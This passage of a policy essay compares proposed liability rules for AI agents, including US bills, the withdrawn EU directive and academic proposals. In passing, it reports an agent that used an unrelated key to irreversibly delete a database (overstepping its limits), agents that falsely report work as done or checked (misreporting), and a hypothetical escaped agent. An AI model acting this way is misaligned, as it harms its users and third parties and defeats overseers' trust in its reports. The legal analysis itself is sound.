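The Future of Life Institute defends such limits by arguing that the firms left with the liability can do little to test or safeguard the underlying model. These firms do have little influence over how a model learns to report its work, but they have much more over keys and backups. The product liability bill would partly account for this by having deployers share liability according to their contribution to the harm.

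### Whether liability slows innovation

The best-known studies support both sides of the argument about innovation. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending. Product innovation rose with liability costs when those costs were low or moderate, but fell when they were very high. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%.

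*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after American states limited the malpractice liability of doctors and hospitals. The fall was largest in the fields where doctors faced the most claims. A likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits will pay more for devices that prevent mistakes. Similarly, deployers that had to pay for their agents' errors would spend more on tools that catch those errors.

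Their later paper, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), begins with jaw implants that failed around 1990. The manufacturer, Vitek, went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Implant patenting fell by roughly a third relative to patenting of other medical devices, but the suppliers' own patenting hardly changed. In 1998 Congress passed a law to protect such suppliers.

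Like DuPont, a model developer supplies many industries and may earn little from any one agent vendor. If it had to pay for all the harm done by agents built on its model, it might refuse to supply small vendors or risky industries. But it could not leave the business as easily as DuPont did, because agents are a much larger part of what it sells.

Patents and research budgets do not measure whether inventions are useful or safe. But most agent vendors now accept very little liability to their customers, and Viscusi and Moore's results suggest that a moderate increase would not slow the vendors' innovation. The implant case is a good reason to avoid rules that make the model developer pay for every loss.

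### Liability for what nobody intended

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, are drafting the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It was a discussion draft as of 4 December, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), puts more emphasis on civil penalties and on leaving states free to adopt stronger protections.

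If the final bill requires no proof of carelessness, it will solve a serious problem for third parties. A rental firm would not have to work out which safeguard was missing or how the developer had graded the model in training. It would only have to show that the agent deleted its bookings and that nobody had intended this. The firm would still recover nothing if the bill did not cover purely financial loss. PocketOS, as a customer, would not ordinarily count as a third party.

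Almost every agent error is unintended, including those a deployer could easily have prevented. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing an outsider a $100,000 loss, and the deployer could prevent it with a $500 review of the agent's keys. If the developer always pays, the deployer saves $500 by skipping the review. If the developer can reclaim half of the loss from a deployer that skipped it, skipping the review costs the deployer $1,000 a year on average. The rule therefore needs to let the developer reclaim part of the loss from careless deployers, which wouldn't reduce what the outsider receives.

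Other federal proposals would help outsiders in narrower ways:

- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would clarify developers' liability for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also describes it as a way to make claims for damages easier.
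- Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make agents' operators, as well as their developers, civilly and criminally liable for hacking, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports.
- Senate negotiators were working in September on a duty of care for AI companies, in a draft that would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

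The hacking bill would give deployers a direct reason to limit what their agents can access. It would not help a supplier who goes unpaid because of a wrong invoice match. Its effect on a case like PocketOS would depend on whether an agent's use of a key that nobody gave it for the job counts as hacking.

A duty of care could remove one obstacle for the rental firms, but only if it covered financial loss. Overriding state laws might take away some of the help claimants already have, such as California's bar on defendants blaming the AI. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, released in March, also combines a duty of care, in this case for chatbot developers, with the overriding of state laws. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* suggests that a general savings clause in the draft might preserve many state laws.

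### Protection in return for disclosure

Some proposals would reduce developers' liability if they disclose more. *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that immunity could encourage companies to be open and to accept outside audits. This would address Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from investigating risks.

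U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in June 2025, applies this idea to tools for professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Developers would be protected from lawsuits over a tool's errors if they published, and kept up to date, information about its training data, testing and known failures. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, a lawyer who filed an AI-written brief without checking it would remain liable to the client. The protection would not cover fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work. The bill was written to take effect on 1 December 2025, but Congress did not pass it by then.

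The accountant who used an agent and filed a client's tax return late would therefore still pay the penalty, and the bill would protect the agent's developer. If a firm used the same agent without an accountant, the bill would not protect the developer. The protection applies mainly where the client already has a professional to sue. The best argument for this arrangement is that a professional who knew an agent's common errors could check for them.

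Daniel Kokotajlo, of the nonprofit AI Futures Project, tentatively endorsed the bill but pointed out that a developer could accept liability and keep its specifications secret. That developer could still be sued. For ordinary agents, though, the expected liability may be too small for the offer of immunity to motivate disclosure. A vendor with 10,000 users and expected annual payouts of $0.12 per user would owe $1,200 a year on average, and it would not spend $50,000 on documentation to avoid that.

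The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, a 2026 bill, would shield developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, or that exceed a set amount of computation, from liability for grave harms. These include harms from chemical or nuclear weapons, and acts by a model that would be crimes if a person had committed them. The bill does not cover ordinary errors in coding and bookkeeping.

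A legislature could make protection from lawsuits depend on precautions instead of disclosure. If vendors were protected only after calibrating their agents and adding confirmation steps, the rule would work much like negligence, which had the lowest total costs in the million-action example. Vendors would also know in advance what the law required. But lawmakers might write today's precautions into the law, leaving vendors no reason to improve on them as models changed.

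### The withdrawn European directive and strict liability

In 2022 the European Commission proposed new rules on defective products and an AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims easier for individuals and businesses to bring. The claimant would have had to show that the defendant was at fault, that the fault had probably influenced the AI system's output, and that the output had caused the damage. The court could then have presumed that the fault caused the output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

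Suppose a supplier went unpaid because a vendor had carelessly left a verification step out of its invoice agent. The supplier would not have needed to explain how the omission led to this wrong match. But it would still have had to prove that the vendor was careless, and national law would have determined whether it could recover a purely financial loss. French law generally compensates such losses when the claimant proves fault, while German tort law is much more restrictive.

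The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The new product rules do not cover a company's financial loss, though supporters of the withdrawal could argue that they help consumers enough. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), Andrea Bertolini's study for the European Parliament, criticised the proposal and recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, which would spare claimants from proving fault. Victims would have one clearly identified operator to sue. However, the European Union's high-risk category mainly covers uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices, so most coding and invoice agents would fall outside it.

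The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still lead to better testing, as it has in computer security.

Gabriel Weil goes much further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes strict liability for harm from advanced AI, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for accidents that could have become catastrophes. The punitive damages are meant to cover disasters so large that no company could pay for them afterwards. For example, suppose an escaped agent causes $10 million of damage, and such escapes have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The developer would owe $10 million in ordinary damages, plus $1 billion in punitive damages for the disaster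 it risked.

Nobody can estimate such chances very precisely, and a large error would make the penalty either trivial or ruinous. Weil replies that limiting damages to harm that has already happened effectively sets the uninsurable risk at zero, which is probably a worse estimate.

Punitive damages could also help with small errors. Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that if victims recover only some of the time, damages should rise to make up for the times they don't. If five of 100 misled airline passengers claimed, multiplying their damages by 20 would raise what the airline pays from C$3,250 to the full C$65,000. But in the United States, the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Civil penalties or class actions would reach the same total more easily.

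### Employees, contractors and companies run by AI

Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) proposes that the people and firms behind an AI system should be liable for it as employers are for their employees. This would remove the liability advantage a firm may gain by replacing a careless clerk with software. But it doesn't solve the problem that software can't be careless in the legal sense.

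In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging an AI system's behaviour by an objective standard, without asking what it intended or knew. A firm should not owe a lower duty of care because it uses an AI agent in place of a person. If a clerk would be careless to delete a live database without checking what it contained, the same act by the firm's agent would also count as careless.

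Under an objective standard, a firm can still be liable for its agent's mistake even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than any clerk, just as a driver with an excellent record is still liable for running a red light. The standard is harder to apply to errors no person would make, or to work no person could do at the same speed. It would mostly affect claims against deployers, who would have more reason to buy reliable agents but could still recover no more from the vendor than their contracts allowed.

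Yao would instead divide liability according to how the person and the agent shared the planning. The court would use the agent's log to determine whether a person set the overall goal, whether a series of steps connected that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether it was a high-risk act that nobody confirmed.

At PocketOS, the agent was trying to fix a login mismatch, so the deletion was connected to its assigned job. But it used a key from an unrelated file, and nobody confirmed the irreversible command. Yao would probably compare the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. Such a person chooses the result but not the methods, and is generally not liable for those methods. Much of the responsibility could then fall on the company that built the agent without a confirmation step. If the agent had abandoned the job for an aim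 of its own, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable.

This rule could reward vague instructions. A deployer that wrote "sort out the database" would have less control over the agent's methods than one that listed every permitted step, and so might be less liable to outsiders. Yao partly addresses this by reducing compensation for users who knowingly give an agent blanket authority. A harder case is a deployer that carelessly gives the same authority without realising it, as Crane says he did with his key.

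Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers. Agents would have to ask before taking high-risk actions, show how uncertain their recommendations are, check during long tasks that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A court could fairly easily tell whether an agent had these features, but it would be harder to tell whether they worked. An agent that is bad at judging which of its patches are likely to be wrong could display a confidence score beside each one and still leave the customer unable to tell which ones to check.

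Arbel and colleagues propose making AI agents themselves accountable through a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each action on its behalf would need a digital certificate, so a victim could trace the action to the A-corp and its owners. The A-corp would pay damages from money that its AI systems needed for their own goals, which would give those systems a reason to avoid causing harm.

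Owners could defeat this incentive by giving an A-corp very little money. If it had $1,000, causing a $100,000 loss would cost it no more than causing a $1,000 loss. The proposal allows for holding owners liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm, and lawmakers could also require insurance. But the incentive works only if the agent considers the cost before acting. An agent that reports unfinished work as done because training rewarded convincing reports may not consider the cost at all. The certificates would still be useful then, because they would show whose agent it was.

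### Rules for false reports and missing checks

Legislators could also target misplaced confidence and missing checks directly, for example by making vendors publish error rates for common types of work. The customer in the invoice example was right not to pay $10 for each check at a 3% error rate, but at 8% the average loss would be $16 per invoice and the check would be worthwhile. Published rates would help customers decide whether to check, and would let careful vendors show that their agents make fewer errors.

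Vendors would have a reason to measure easy tasks, and results depend heavily on the choice of test, as the very different figures for Claude Fable 5 showed. An independent body would therefore have to choose the tasks and change them often. Publishing the results could also weaken customers' claims, since a vendor could say that the customers had accepted a known risk.

Another option is a warranty, which vendors could not disclaim, that the agent did what it reported doing. The warranty would not cover whether the work was correct. If the invoice agent marked matches "verified" without re-reading the orders, the vendor would owe the $4,000 a month that re-reading would have saved, so it would pay $50 for the check. The customer would still bear the $2,000 cost of the errors that re-reading misses, and so would have a reason to look for them when that was cheap enough.

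The AI LEAD Act comes close to this. It treats any "material, positive statement" about a product as an express warranty and restricts the terms that could limit that warranty. But the developer must have made the statement, and it is unclear whether an agent's own "Done" would count. A short statutory rule could settle the question for business customers as well as individuals.

A vendor could avoid breaking the warranty by having its agent label every match "not checked", which would make the agent no more accurate. But customers would no longer be relying on checks that never happened, and they could choose a rival that offered real ones. The warranty would prevent false reports more reliably than it would lead vendors to add checks, because added checks would depend on customers being willing to pay for them.

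As a third measure, Yao suggests that missing or selective logs should count against whoever controlled the logging, either by allowing an inference against that party or by requiring it to disprove the claim. Suppose an error costs a customer $10,000, and complete logs would show that the vendor was at fault in 60% of such cases. With logs, the vendor pays $6,000 on average. If customers could prove fault in only 10% of cases without logs, the vendor would pay an average of $1,000, so it would save money by not keeping them. If the vendor were instead presumed to be at fault and could not disprove it without logs, it would pay the full $10,000 each time, so it would keep logs.

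Detailed logs can contain passwords and customers' personal data, so keeping them also creates a risk. A rule could require logs only for high-risk actions and let companies delete them after a fixed period. It should also apply to a deployer that switches logging off. A presumption wouldn't remove the liability cap or create a claim where the law recognises none, so it would work best alongside a warranty.

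### How the rules compare

The answers in the table assume that courts keep their general bar on claims for purely financial loss unless a rule changes it.

| Rule | Does it reach a business customer's financial loss? | Does it survive a disclaimer? | Does it keep the deployer careful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Probably not directly, because only individuals and governments can sue | Yes, unless the limit on liability is reasonable | Weakly, because a solvent developer usually replaces the deployer |
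| Model state product liability bill | Only if state law already allows it | It voids contracts that shift liability; caps are less certain | Yes, deployers share liability |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably not, because it protects third parties | Probably, because outsiders never accepted the terms | Only if developers can reclaim a share from careless deployers |
| Hawley and Murphy's hacking bill | Only if the error counts as hacking | Probably, for outsiders | Yes, operators are liable too |
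| RISE Act | No, it removes some claims against developers | It gives developers protection beyond their contracts | Yes, professionals remain liable |
| Withdrawn EU directive | Where national law compensates such losses | It left this to national law | Yes, fault still matters |
| Strict liability with punitive damages | Not without a change to the bar on financial loss | Yes, for outsiders | Only if careless deployers lose compensation or pay a share |
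| AI agent judged like an employee | No, it mainly helps outsiders sue the deployer | Yes, for outsiders | Yes, strongly |
| Liability by shared planning | Not by itself | Not by itself | Partly; vague instructions may reduce liability |
| A-corps | Only if the A-corp's contract or tort law allows it | No, an A-corp could negotiate a cap | Partly, if owners risk their own money |
| Published error rates | No, but customers could avoid some losses | Yes, as a duty to publish | Yes, customers would know when to check |
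| Warranty of accurate reports | Yes, for losses an honest report or a real check would have prevented | Yes | Mostly, because other errors stay with the deployer |
| Presumption from missing logs | Only if the customer already has a claim | No, the cap still applies | Yes, if it also covers deployers that control the logs |
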